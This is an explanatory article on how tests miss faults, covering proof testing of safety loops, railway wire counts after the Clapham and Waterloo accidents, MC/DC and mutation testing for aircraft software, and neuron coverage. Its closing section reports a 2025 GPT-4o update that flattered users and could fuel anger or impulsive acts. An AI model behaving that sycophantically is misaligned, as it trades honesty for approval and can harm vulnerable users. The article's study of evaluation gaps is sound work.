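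A plant can also collect its own data. Green and Bell give the example of 750 identical devices that suffer 14 dangerous failures in ten years, a rate of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. This is better evidence than a generic database, but faults that the test cannot reveal will not appear in the test records. If the tests on those devices had a coverage of 80 percent and nothing else exposed the remaining faults, the real rate would be about a quarter higher. Kriescher suggests valve repair companies as another source, since they usually record what they find when they examine a failed valve.

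Kriescher's own approach still uses expert judgement but processes it with a fuzzy inference system, which converts rough categories such as "low" and "high" into numbers. Its coverage estimates differed from those of a conventional analysis by up to 3 percent for full stroke tests and up to 22 percent for partial ones. Kriescher concludes that operators could double the usual intervals for both kinds of test. That seems a lot to conclude from this evidence, because part of the validation compared the system's results with experts' datasets, and the experts could be wrong.

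According to Kriescher, many operators leave coverage out of the calculation. This is worse than using a rough estimate, because it amounts to assuming 100 percent coverage. Making even a rough estimate requires somebody to list the failures that the test cannot reveal.

### What a second channel adds

An operator who needs a lower probability of failure can install a second channel, so that either channel can shut down the process. If the two fail independently, there will rarely be a time when neither is working. But some causes, such as a corrosive atmosphere, a lost air supply or a technician who makes the same mistake twice, can disable both. Engineers write β for the share of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause.

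A shared cause affects both channels together, so for those failures the second channel is no help. Their contribution is β times the probability of failure of a single channel. If β is 10 percent, a second channel can make the system at most about ten times as dependable. The table applies Rausand and Lundteigen's two-channel formula to the earlier loop, again ignoring repair time:

| Arrangement | Perfect yearly test | Yearly test with 80% coverage |
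|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 (level 2) | 0.0123 (level 1) |
| Two channels, no shared causes | 0.00003 (level 4) | 0.0002 (level 3) |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.0005 (level 3) | 0.0014 (level 2) |

With the incomplete test, shared causes account for about 88 percent of the 0.0014. The incomplete test lowers the system by one level in every row, with or without a second channel. All these figures also assume that testers check each channel separately.

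The value of β is also an estimate, and test methods can affect it. If technicians test two float alarms with the same rod, both can pass even with holes in their floats. HSE recommends physical separation, different types of equipment, and independent maintenance and test procedures to guard against shared causes of failure. At Texas City, leaking isolation valves had kept technicians from removing the tower's level transmitter for repair. The leaks had probably also kept them from cleaning the sight glasses, which had been too dirty to use for years. Operators could have seen the real level through these windows if they had been clean, and technicians needed them to calibrate the transmitter properly.

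### What British inspectors look for

HSE's specialist inspectors compare the testing at onshore major hazard sites with IEC 61511 and IEC 61508. According to HSE, a loop's risk reduction depends on both the assumptions in the calculation and the coverage of the actual test. If the calculation assumes that the yearly test reveals every dangerous failure, the inspector needs to see a procedure that could reveal them all. If some parts can't be tested directly, HSE expects the operator to use other methods to maintain the loop's reliability.

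Operators of the most hazardous sites also have to submit a safety report. HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells assessors to expect the operator to state how often it tests its safety loops, explain how it chose that interval, and justify any departure from the standards. The operator can demonstrate its maintenance arrangements with one representative loop that protects against a major accident. This keeps the report manageable, but the operator may choose a loop that it maintains unusually well. According to SAFTENG's *Principles for proof testing of safety instrumented systems in the chemical industry*, inspectors also have a checklist for site visits, which came out of research for HSE into how companies test their loops.

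According to the safety consultants Green and Bell, a good test procedure gives the reading at which the loop should act, with a tolerance, and how quickly it should respond. It tests every combination of sensors that is supposed to trigger a shutdown, and checks that the loop moves to a safe state if it loses its signal or air supply. They also warn about common omissions, such as failing to check for blockages in the narrow pipes that connect a pressure sensor to the process. A senior, competent person should try out the procedure before the plant adopts it, in case some steps are impossible in practice.

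The records should include who did the test, when, and with which instruments. If an instrument later turns out to be inaccurate, the operator has to recheck the equipment tested with it since its last good calibration. The technician should record the condition of the loop before and after any adjustment. If the record contains only the final condition, a valve that was stuck until somebody freed it will look as if it had worked all along. For each fault, the record should also state whether the loop would have worked in a real emergency.

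An inspector also needs to know how the technician triggered the response. At Texas City, an entry that read "alarm tested, passed" could have been true even if nobody had tested whether the float would rise by itself. An inspector could have seen that omission if the entry had read "raised float with rod".

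## Railway signalling: finding wires that are not on the drawings

Railway signal engineers look for wires missing from the drawings by counting the wires that are installed. Nuclear operators could not have found such wires by comparing their drawings with their test procedures.

Extra wires are especially dangerous in railway signalling because they can keep a signal from turning red when a train is on the track ahead. Engineers divide the track into sections, each with a relay that opens when a train is in that section. The current that holds a signal at yellow or green has to pass through the relays of the sections beyond it, so a train in any of them cuts the current and turns the signal red. A broken wire also turns the signal red, which delays trains but does not risk a collision. An extra wire can carry current past an open relay and hold the signal at yellow or green, which engineers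 call a wrong-side failure.

### The wire at Clapham Junction

On Sunday 27 November 1988, a senior technician was rewiring the controls of a signal in the relay room at Clapham Junction, in south London. The old wire ran directly from a fuse to a relay called DM. The new design sent the current through a second relay, DL, so that a train in DL's section of track would also turn the signal red.

The technician connected the new wires correctly. He should also have disconnected the old wire at both ends, cut it back, taped the bare end and tied it out of the way. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry, found that he had left it attached to the fuse. At relay DM he had detached it but only pushed it aside, still bare and at its full length. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, thought somebody had probably interrupted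 the technician just before he finished.

The loose end was touching nothing, so no current flowed through the wire and the circuit worked as designed. In a functional test, which checks how the circuit operates, a tester could have simulated a train in DL's section, seen the signal turn red and passed the circuit. That result would have been correct, but only while the wire stayed where it was.

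Two weeks later, the same technician replaced the relay next to DM. The work moved the old wire so that its bare end touched its former terminal again. The rules did not require a testing engineer to check the work because the new relay was the same kind as the old one. The next morning, a train from Poole passed the signal and ran into the back of a stationary train, then struck an empty one on the next track. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

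Engineers found the fault within about three hours. They counted two wires on the fuse, but the wiring diagram showed only one. At the other end, the voltage to the signal disappeared whenever a supervisor pushed the bare wire away from the relay.

### How to count wires

The engineers had in effect done a wire count, although two weeks too late. In a wire count, somebody goes to every terminal the work affected, counts its wires and compares the number with the design. Two people can do this quickly, with one calling out the numbers and the other reading the diagram. If the numbers differ, they have to trace the wires to find out whether the installation or the diagram is wrong. Under the modern British rules, which the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes in *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), they must resolve every difference before the equipment goes back into use.

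The table shows a count on a simplified version of the Clapham circuit, as the technician left it on 27 November:

| Terminal | Wires on the diagram | Wires found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 1 | 2 | 1 surplus |
| Relay DL, side towards the fuse | 1 | 1 | none |
| Relay DL, side towards DM | 1 | 1 | none |
| Relay DM | 1 | 1 | none |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 1 surplus |

An inspector counting wires at relay DM will find nothing wrong, because the old wire is no longer attached there and can be detected only at the fuse. The total also helps. Each properly connected wire adds two to it, so a complete count should be even, and a total of five means that at least one wire has a loose end.

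If the technician had also detached the wire from the fuse, the count would have come to four and passed, even though the wire was still in place. The wire could then have caused trouble only if both ends had moved back, and the technician should also have cut, taped and tied it to prevent that. A count also misses two wires that an installer has swapped, since each terminal still has the right number. The instruction for testing new signalling at the time of the accident therefore also required a buzzer test, in which a buzzer sounds if two points are electrically connected.

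A wire count after the second job might well have missed the old wire, because the new relay's terminals did not include the fuse, which was in another part of the room. The best opportunity for a count was on 27 November, when the technician had finished by lunchtime and had plenty of time before the testing started, with colleagues available to help.

### Why nobody counted

In May 1987, British Rail's Southern Region had instructed staff to "Carry out a wire count on all free-wired safety relays and terminations". The count had to be independent, because an installer who checks his own work may see what he meant to do instead of what he did. But the technician had never known anyone to count wires after him. His supervisor spent the day working with a gang on the track and never entered the relay room. The tester, who was filling in temporarily, thought his job was only to do the functional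 test.

A different tester would probably not have changed the outcome. The tester's predecessor had glanced at the instruction and filed it, and the engineer who had recently led testing for the whole region thought it was not yet in force. Yet the predecessor had drafted a certificate stating that the work had passed testing in accordance with the instruction, and the temporary tester signed it. An inspector who relied on the certificate would have believed that somebody had counted the wires.

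The region had already had a clear warning in November 1985, when a signal near Oxted, south of London, wrongly showed green, partly because a terminal that should have had one wire had two. An internal inquiry found that some staff left old and new wires connected to speed up the changeover. It called for full wire counts, and managers at all four of the region's depots received the report. But the region ran no training courses on testing in the three years before Clapham.

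Hidden was certain that a proper count would have prevented the accident. That is hard to dispute, given how the engineers later found the wire, but a careless count might not have prevented it. The supervisor said that he usually inspected the relay racks by walking around them in poor light without a lamp, looking only at the tops of the relays at his own height.

### Separate people and separate tests

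Britain's railways reformed how they design, install and test signalling after Hidden's inquiry. Under the current rules, one designer prepares the detailed drawings and another checks them. Installers fit the wires, and then people who took no part in the design or installation test them. A tester who finds a mistake can ask an installer to correct it but must not do the work personally. A different tester then checks the correction.

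There are three kinds of testing, and a different person or team has to do each:

| Test | What the tester does | Example of a fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | compares the installed relays and wires visually with the design | a surplus wire that touches nothing |
| Functional testing | checks that the circuits operate as the design says | a relay contact that does not close |
| Principles testing | checks the signalling using knowledge of how a safe railway should behave | a mistake in the design itself |

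Verification and functional testing both rely on the design being correct, and sometimes it is not. Six months before the Clapham accident, a driver waiting at a red signal near Queenstown Road, the next station towards London, saw the train ahead leave. His signal should have changed to yellow but went straight to green. The designers had left one section of track out of the signal's controls. The installed wires could have matched the design drawing, so a wire count might not have revealed the error. The track was straight, and the driver could see that something was wrong.

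A drawing can also be correct but incomplete. At Clapham, the relay room had too little space, so the technician agreed with the design office to run some of the wiring through another room. The office did not issue a new drawing, so the only detailed record of the extra connections was in his notebook. Anyone counting the wires would have needed that notebook to tell an approved change from a mistake.

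### Waterloo: a change to make the test work

In August 2017, contractors were rebuilding part of London Waterloo station and testing the new signalling. They had connected a test desk to the interlocking, the relay circuits that stop signallers from setting conflicting routes. The desk's switches could imitate equipment on the track, including points, the movable rails that direct trains from one line to another. After each test session, testers disconnected the desk by removing links, but 664 of its wires stayed attached to the interlocking while trains were running.

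One set of points, number 1524, had three pairs of movable rails, A, B and C. When the contractors installed the desk in 2016, a single circuit confirmed that all three were in position. In June 2017 they gave C its own circuit, but nobody updated the desk, so it could now simulate only A and B.

On 13 August, a principles tester at the signalling centre in Wimbledon noticed that C was not responding. He phoned a functional tester in the Waterloo relay room, who worked out how to join the two circuits with four extra wires. The functional tester said that an installer had fitted the wires, but RAIB thought the tester had probably fitted them himself. The principles tester confirmed that the display was now correct. His check was good evidence that the desk worked, but the added wires had made the interlocking less safe.

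The functional tester did not record the wires, because he expected somebody to remove them with the rest of the desk. They were still there when trains started running again. If C was in position, the interlocking could now register A and B as in position too, even if they were not. This is masking, as in the two-channel pump, except that here the test team had created it.

Nothing went wrong on 14 August, because all three pairs of rails were already in the right position for the trains. That night, testers switched the points over and back again. Someone had locked C in place, but nobody had secured A and B, although the test plan required it. As A and B began to return, the interlocking treated C's position as theirs and cut the power to their motor, so they stopped halfway. Early the next morning, a passenger train left platform 11 on a green signal. Its driver noticed the misaligned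 rails and braked, but the train hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. No injuries were reported.

The functional tester had safer options. He could have used test straps, which are numbered wires that testers sign out, count and sign back in. He did not use them because he wanted a repair that would last beyond his shift. To get a lasting repair, he should have reported the problem so the signalling designers could design and check a change.

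The designers of the interlocking had not added the desk's 664 wires to their documents. If they had, they would probably have realised that their changes affected the desk. The omission also undermined the final wire count, which was not due until the end of the works and so played no part in the collision. The person counting would have found wires at 664 terminals that the design did not show, and could easily have missed a dangerous one among so many harmless ones. The count was due to take place in a single night, but checking all these wires would have taken one person about 22 hours, even at two minutes each.

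During earlier stages of the work, testers checked terminals that had desk wires on them. They should have reported that the numbers did not match, but none of them did.

### Surplus parts inside a replacement

A surplus wire can also arrive inside new equipment. In June 2020, a maintenance team at Dalwhinnie, in the Scottish Highlands, replaced one of the two machines that moved the points on a crossover between two tracks. RAIB's *Wrong side signalling failure and derailment at Dalwhinnie* (2022) explains that the replacement contained a wire and a metal link needed only where a machine worked alone. They allowed the signalling to show that both ends of the crossover were correctly set when one was not. The checks and wire counts before and after installation missed them. If the people counting thought the machine was the right type, the extra conductors could easily have looked normal.

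One more test, of how the signalling responded when the two ends of the crossover were in different positions, could have revealed the error. The team had to wait for the signaller to arrive, and after this interruption the tester wrongly believed the test had been done. Nine months later, an empty train derailed on the crossover at about 33 mph. Nobody was hurt, but the speed limit through the station was 70 mph.

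The tester was also less independent than he might have been. He was one of five people from the same depot working overtime, and he was in charge of the whole job as well as its testing. RAIB thought that unclear standards for how testers and installers should work together had probably contributed to the accident.

RAIB's *Incident at Greenhill Upper Junction* (2010) describes a similar earlier case in another Scottish point machine. The machine was installed in January 2009 with extra wiring that nobody detected until after a train had run through wrongly set points.

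### Fading memory and the industry's response

After Waterloo, RAIB warned that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham as people with personal knowledge of the accident retired or left front-line work. The rules were still in place, but some staff no longer understood why they had to follow them so strictly. The functional tester at Waterloo had joined the railway in 2002, fourteen years after Clapham. When RAIB published its findings on Dalwhinnie, chief inspector Andrew Hall saw "an alarming similarity" to both earlier accidents.

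Fading memory is plausibly part of the explanation but cannot be all of it, because Southern Region's engineers ignored the lesson of Oxted within three years, when many of the people involved were still there. Hidden blamed poor training and managers who never checked whether staff followed the instruction. Teaching new recruits about Clapham may help them understand the rules, but someone still has to check that they count the wires.

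The industry's response to Waterloo included articles and presentations about past accidents, and the tester's employer began training all its staff in safe behaviour every year. RAIB also asked Network Rail, which owns the track and signals, to monitor whether staff followed the rules and to assess skills such as judging when to ask for help.

Network Rail has since revised its handbook for testing signalling during maintenance. Stewart (2025), of the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reports in *Wrong side signalling failure and derailment at Dalwhinnie* that the new version strengthens the separation between installers and testers. It also requires staff to check a replacement's type and configuration before sending it to the site. Suppliers and contractors must follow it too, a point raised in correspondence about an incident in October 2022, when two trains were in the same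 signal section at South Wingfield, in Derbyshire. The regulator has closed its follow-up of these recommendations, which means it accepts that Network Rail has acted on them, but this does not yet show that the new checks catch more faults.

Network Rail also inspected similar point machines around the country and found two sets of points that needed correcting. In its Southern region, the problem was a wire that did not belong in the circuit. It was found only when somebody put the handle into the machine, which changed the circuit. In the north-west, a senior engineer made an unannounced visit on the night of the inspections to check whether staff were doing them properly. They were having trouble getting access to the equipment, and he had to resolve this with the people running the trains.

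## Aircraft software: measuring which code and conditions the tests ran

Software can contain code that its design documents do not mention. To find it, developers of aircraft software record which code runs during their tests, and they have to explain any code that never runs.

Most of these developers follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept compliance with it as a basis for approving the software in an aircraft. The standard kept the main coverage requirements of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explained those requirements for certifiers and developers. NASA published the tutorial, and its four writers worked at NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA.

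### Tests that come from the requirements

Developers first write down what the software must do, and testers derive the tests from those requirements. For example, spoilers are wing panels that rise after landing to reduce lift. One requirement might be: "Raise the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground."

A tester can work out from this sentence what should happen on any landing. A tester who started from the code would tend to accept whatever the code did as correct, and could not notice a requirement the programmer had forgotten. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, has clarified that the standard's definition of a test case does not permit tests written from the code. Some people in the industry had thought it might.

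The testers then check that every requirement has tests, including tests with abnormal inputs. Next they measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the program ran during those same tests. At one verification company, engineers measure this coverage for the most critical software by rerunning the functional tests, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

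Many coverage tools insert probes, extra instructions that record when a section of the program runs. The probes take up memory and time, and they can change how the compiler translates the program into machine instructions. Developers therefore have to show that the probes neither hide nor introduce an error, usually by running the same tests with and without them. Hardware monitors leave the program unchanged but may count instructions that the processor fetched and never executed.

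### Explaining code that never ran

If some code did not run, the developers have to find out why. Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible explanations, which the table applies to the spoilers:

| Explanation | Example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | nobody tested a landing on the right wheels alone | write the test from the requirement and run it |
| Missing requirement | a programmer added a short delay for bumpy runways, and nobody recorded it | decide whether the delay belongs there, then write a requirement and test it |
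| Dead code | instructions from an earlier version that nothing uses any more | remove them |
| Deactivated code | instructions for optional equipment that this aircraft does not have | document why they are there and show that they cannot run by accident |

NASA has a similar rule for its own software. *SWE-189* lists four possible reasons for coverage below 100 percent and requires the project manager to act on whichever one applies.

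Of these, missing requirements are the hardest to find any other way. Programmers constantly make choices that the specification leaves open, and a choice nobody writes down is missing from the inventory, like the start button in the pump example.

Software is easier to list in full than wiring, because a tool can list every line of code without anyone visiting a relay room. But the list depends on which form of the program the tool examines. One line of source code, the text that programmers write, can become several machine instructions. The tutorial cites an estimate by Boris Beizer, an author on software testing, that tests that run every source statement in logic-heavy code may run 75 percent or less of its machine instructions. DO-178B allowed developers to measure coverage on the source code, but for the most critical software they also had to verify any machine instructions they could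 not trace to the source code.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

A statement is a single instruction in the source code, and statement coverage requires the tests to run each one at least once. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, such as the check for whether to raise the spoilers. Decision coverage requires the tests to make every decision come out true at least once and false at least once.

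A condition is one of the true-or-false parts of a decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The standard assigns software to a level according to how serious a failure could be:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | statement, decision and MC/DC |
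| B | hazardous | statement and decision |
| C | major | statement |
| D | minor | none |

The standard sets no testing requirements for level E software, whose failure would not affect safety. At levels A to C, the tests must also cover how parts of the program pass data and control to each other. These connections are like the conductors between the two sets of tests at Fermi 2.

The spoiler requirement is the decision "A and (B or C)". A means the pilot has armed the spoilers, B means the left wheels are on the ground, and C means the right wheels are on the ground. With T for true and F for false, TTF describes a landing with the spoilers armed and only the left wheels on the ground.

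| Test | Armed (A) | Left wheels down (B) | Right wheels down (C) | Should the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF are enough for decision coverage, because the answer is "yes" once and "no" once. But C is false in both tests, so both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the right wheels and written "A and B".

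Adding TFF and TFT gives MC/DC. TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the result on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C. Testing B and C separately is like testing the pump's two channels one at a time, so that neither can mask the other's failure.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, that is four tests compared with eight. With 36, it is 37 compared with about 69 billion, and running all 69 billion at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years. Decisions that large are rare. The tutorial reports that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five aircraft units, about four in five had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

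The percentage also depends on how the programmer laid out the code. Suppose one line of the spoiler decision computes "B or C" and the next combines the result with A. The tests TTF, FFT and TFF then achieve MC/DC on each line. But C is true only in FFT, when the spoilers are not armed, so no test checks that the right wheels can raise the spoilers. Hayhurst and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that full coverage of each part of a decision does not guarantee full coverage of the whole decision.

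### How a certifier follows the trail

A 1998 FAA job aid divided the certifier's work on software into four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and the final product. The tutorial adds detailed questions about coverage, most of them for the verification review. It suggests picking some requirements at random and examining their tests and results.

Suppose the certifier picks the spoiler requirement and follows it through the developer's files:

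1. A traceability matrix, which links requirements to tests, should lead from the requirement to the four tests.
2. Each test procedure should give the inputs and the expected result, both worked out from the requirement.
3. The results should identify the version of the program that the testers ran and show what it did in each test.
4. The coverage record should show that these tests ran the spoiler decision and that each condition affected it.

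Test results from an earlier version of the software may not apply to the version that will fly. The certifier also checks that each failed test has an explanation and that, if the developers changed the code in response, they reran the tests the change could affect.

A certifier can check an MC/DC claim by hand using the tutorial's method, which is to draw the decision as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, write the test inputs on the drawing, and cross out any input whose effect is blocked by another input. For example, when the spoilers are unarmed, the state of the wheels can't change the result, so the test FFT provides no evidence about C. The certifier then compares the remaining inputs with the minimum set each gate needs and checks that the circuit's outputs match the expected results.

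The same method can expose the limits of a coverage tool. Some tools monitor only part of a very long decision, or none of it, and some miss entry or exit points. If nobody will independently verify a tool's output, the developers have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works well enough to rely on.

Sampling is good at finding habits, such as testers never recording the expected result, because almost any sample will contain an example. It is much worse at finding isolated gaps. If one requirement in a hundred has a broken trail, a certifier who examines 20 at random has about an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

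The FAA has since given its staff more freedom in these reviews. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility, and FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) tells staff to use good judgement in situations the instructions do not cover. This lets certifiers concentrate on the riskiest software but also makes the depth of a review depend more on who does it.

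### An error that coverage exposes

Coverage can reveal a mistake even when every test has passed. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer mistypes A as B, so the code reads "B and (B xor C)". The faulty code gives the correct answer in all four tests (FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT).

The coverage analysis then shows a gap, because the "xor" needs a test in which B is false, but in this code a false B makes the whole decision false and hides the result of the "xor". An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice that the code has no A. The test TFT would also expose the error, because the requirement gives "true" and the code gives "false".

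This is the intended use of coverage under the standard. A low figure shows that the tests written from the requirements were inadequate or that something is wrong with the code. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against treating MC/DC as a testing method and against using the source code to derive every test's inputs. Doing so can raise the percentage without revealing why the original tests fell short.

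### Errors that coverage leaves hidden

A coverage tool records only that the code ran, so tests can reach full coverage even if nobody checks the results. Under DO-178C, code counts as tested only if somebody has also compared its behaviour with the requirement. The tool cannot verify that this comparison was made, so the certifier has to look for evidence of it in the test procedures and results.

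Structural coverage can miss a function that the programmer forgot to write, because there is no code to count. Suppose the spoilers should also retract when the pilot applies full power to abandon a landing. If the programmer left this out, the tests can still run every line and reach 100 percent structural coverage. A test written from the requirement would find the omission, but if the requirement is missing too, neither structural coverage nor requirements coverage will reveal it.

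Tests can also miss an error because their input values are too far apart. If a program should act when a number is 5,000 or less, the inputs −30,000 and 30,000 produce both outcomes and satisfy MC/DC. They would do the same if the programmer had typed 500 by mistake. The tutorial recommends testing close to the limit, generally with three tests.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests catch errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault planted on purpose (a seeded fault), such as an "or" in place of an "and". The tool runs the tests on every copy, and the mutation score is the share of copies on which at least one test fails.

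The table shows eight altered versions of the decision "A and (B or C)". This decision is a single statement, so one test gives full statement coverage, two give full decision coverage and four give full MC/DC.

| Altered version | Statement coverage (TTF) | Decision coverage (TTF, FTF) | MC/DC (TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and (B and C) | caught | caught | caught |
| A and C | caught | caught | caught |
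| A or (B or C) | missed | caught | caught |
| B or C | missed | caught | caught |
| A and B | missed | missed | caught |
| A | missed | missed | caught |
| (A and B) or C | missed | missed | missed |
| A and (B xor C) | missed | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The score rises with the stricter measures, but so does the number of tests, and more tests would catch more errors anyway. A fair comparison uses the same number of tests. The four tests in which the pilot never arms the spoilers (FFF, FFT, FTF and FTT) catch only three of the eight altered versions, or 38 percent. In this example, the choice of tests matters as well as their number. A different list of altered versions would produce different scores.

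The two versions that pass all four tests are dangerous. "(A and B) or C" raises the spoilers whenever the right wheels are down, even if the pilot has not armed them. A programmer could easily write this by accident, because "A and B or C" without brackets means the same thing in many programming languages. "A and (B xor C)" leaves the spoilers down when both sets of wheels are on the ground, which is the normal position after landing. A coverage tool would report 100 percent MC/DC for either version.

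Two more tests catch both errors. TTT is an ordinary landing, and FTT is the same landing with the spoilers unarmed. A tester working from the requirement would probably start with TTT, but someone seeking the fewest tests that satisfy MC/DC could leave it out.

Mutation testing also reveals unchecked results. If the tests run all the code but nobody checks the outputs, coverage is 100 percent but the mutation score is zero, unless some altered copies crash. However, some changes have no effect, such as replacing "B or C" with "C or B", and somebody may have to identify these by hand. Every altered copy also needs its own test run, which takes a long time for a large program. Nor can the method alter a function that the programmer never wrote. DO-178C does not require mutation testing.

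### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage measures very little of a neural network's behavior. The code consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, and almost any input will run nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training. Testing a single photograph could therefore achieve full statement coverage of a network that misclassifies most other photographs.

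*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and it outputs a number. The tester chooses a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds that threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the total.

Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with the share of Python code lines that ran, using ten randomly chosen inputs for each network. They concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the tests were. They also ran three networks on all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Neuron coverage was 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent.

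The comparison shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between tests with almost equal code coverage, but not that tests with higher neuron coverage find more errors. It is also unclear what developers should do about the 42.3 percent of neurons that stayed below the threshold in the first network. Developers can trace an unexecuted line of code to a missing test or requirement, or delete it if it is dead. A neuron usually has no requirement of its own, so developers cannot say what it should have done or whether it matters that it stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would also raise the neuron coverage percentage without adding a test.

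Other researchers refined the measure. One version divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version, based on MC/DC, that looks for cases where a change in the sign of one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that calculates six such measures and tried them on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway.

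The main objection is in the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A network is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when somebody makes small changes to its input. If coverage is only weakly related to robustness, a developer cannot use a high coverage percentage as evidence that the network is robust. The MC/DC version has the same problem. The requirement for the spoiler decision specifies what effect each condition should have, but there is usually no such requirement for a pair of neurons.

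### What aviation guidance asks of machine learning

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains why standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI-based systems. These standards are designed for software in which developers turn requirements into code, whereas a machine-learning system gets much of its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a concept called learning assurance, which extends the checks to the data and the training process.

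In broad terms, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model on data not used in training. The second issue of this guidance, which EASA published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The agency took comments until 12 August 2026.

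These concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments as of September 2026. A second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is due to follow.

The industry's own standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE International are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of how far it suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

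Certifiers do not yet have an accepted equivalent of MC/DC for neural networks. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines current verification methods and notes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Learning assurance replaces the list of code with a list of operating conditions, which is harder to check for completeness because people have to think of the conditions, whereas a tool can list every line of a program. For a system that recognises runways in camera images, they might list daylight, darkness, rain and fog, and collect thousands of images of each. If nobody thought of snow, the data could cover every condition on the list without including any snow-covered runways.

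## AI safety benchmarks: harms and conditions the suites leave out

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and could reinforce their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

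The update had done well in most of its tests. Developers test a model with an evaluation suite, a set of tests that supports a claim about its safety. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI also used expert testers and a trial with real users:

| Check before release | What it examined | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | generally good |
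| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | no failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | ratings, preferences and usage | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | how the model behaved in conversation | some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet produced a release test. The company also had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. The testers felt a vague unease about the update, but results were good everywhere else, and OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong.

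The user trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it believes such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials use the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will tend to pass a trial that counts their ratings. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have been caused by a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

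OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A reviewer who had compared it with the release tests, as aircraft certifiers compare requirements with test cases, could have found that no test covered this requirement. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

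### Counting the empty categories

Researchers look for missing harms and conditions by auditing a suite's test items. They list the harms or test conditions, define each entry, and match every item to the entries it tests. Another person should independently match a sample of the items to check whether the definitions are clear. The researchers then count the items under each entry and report any entries that have none.

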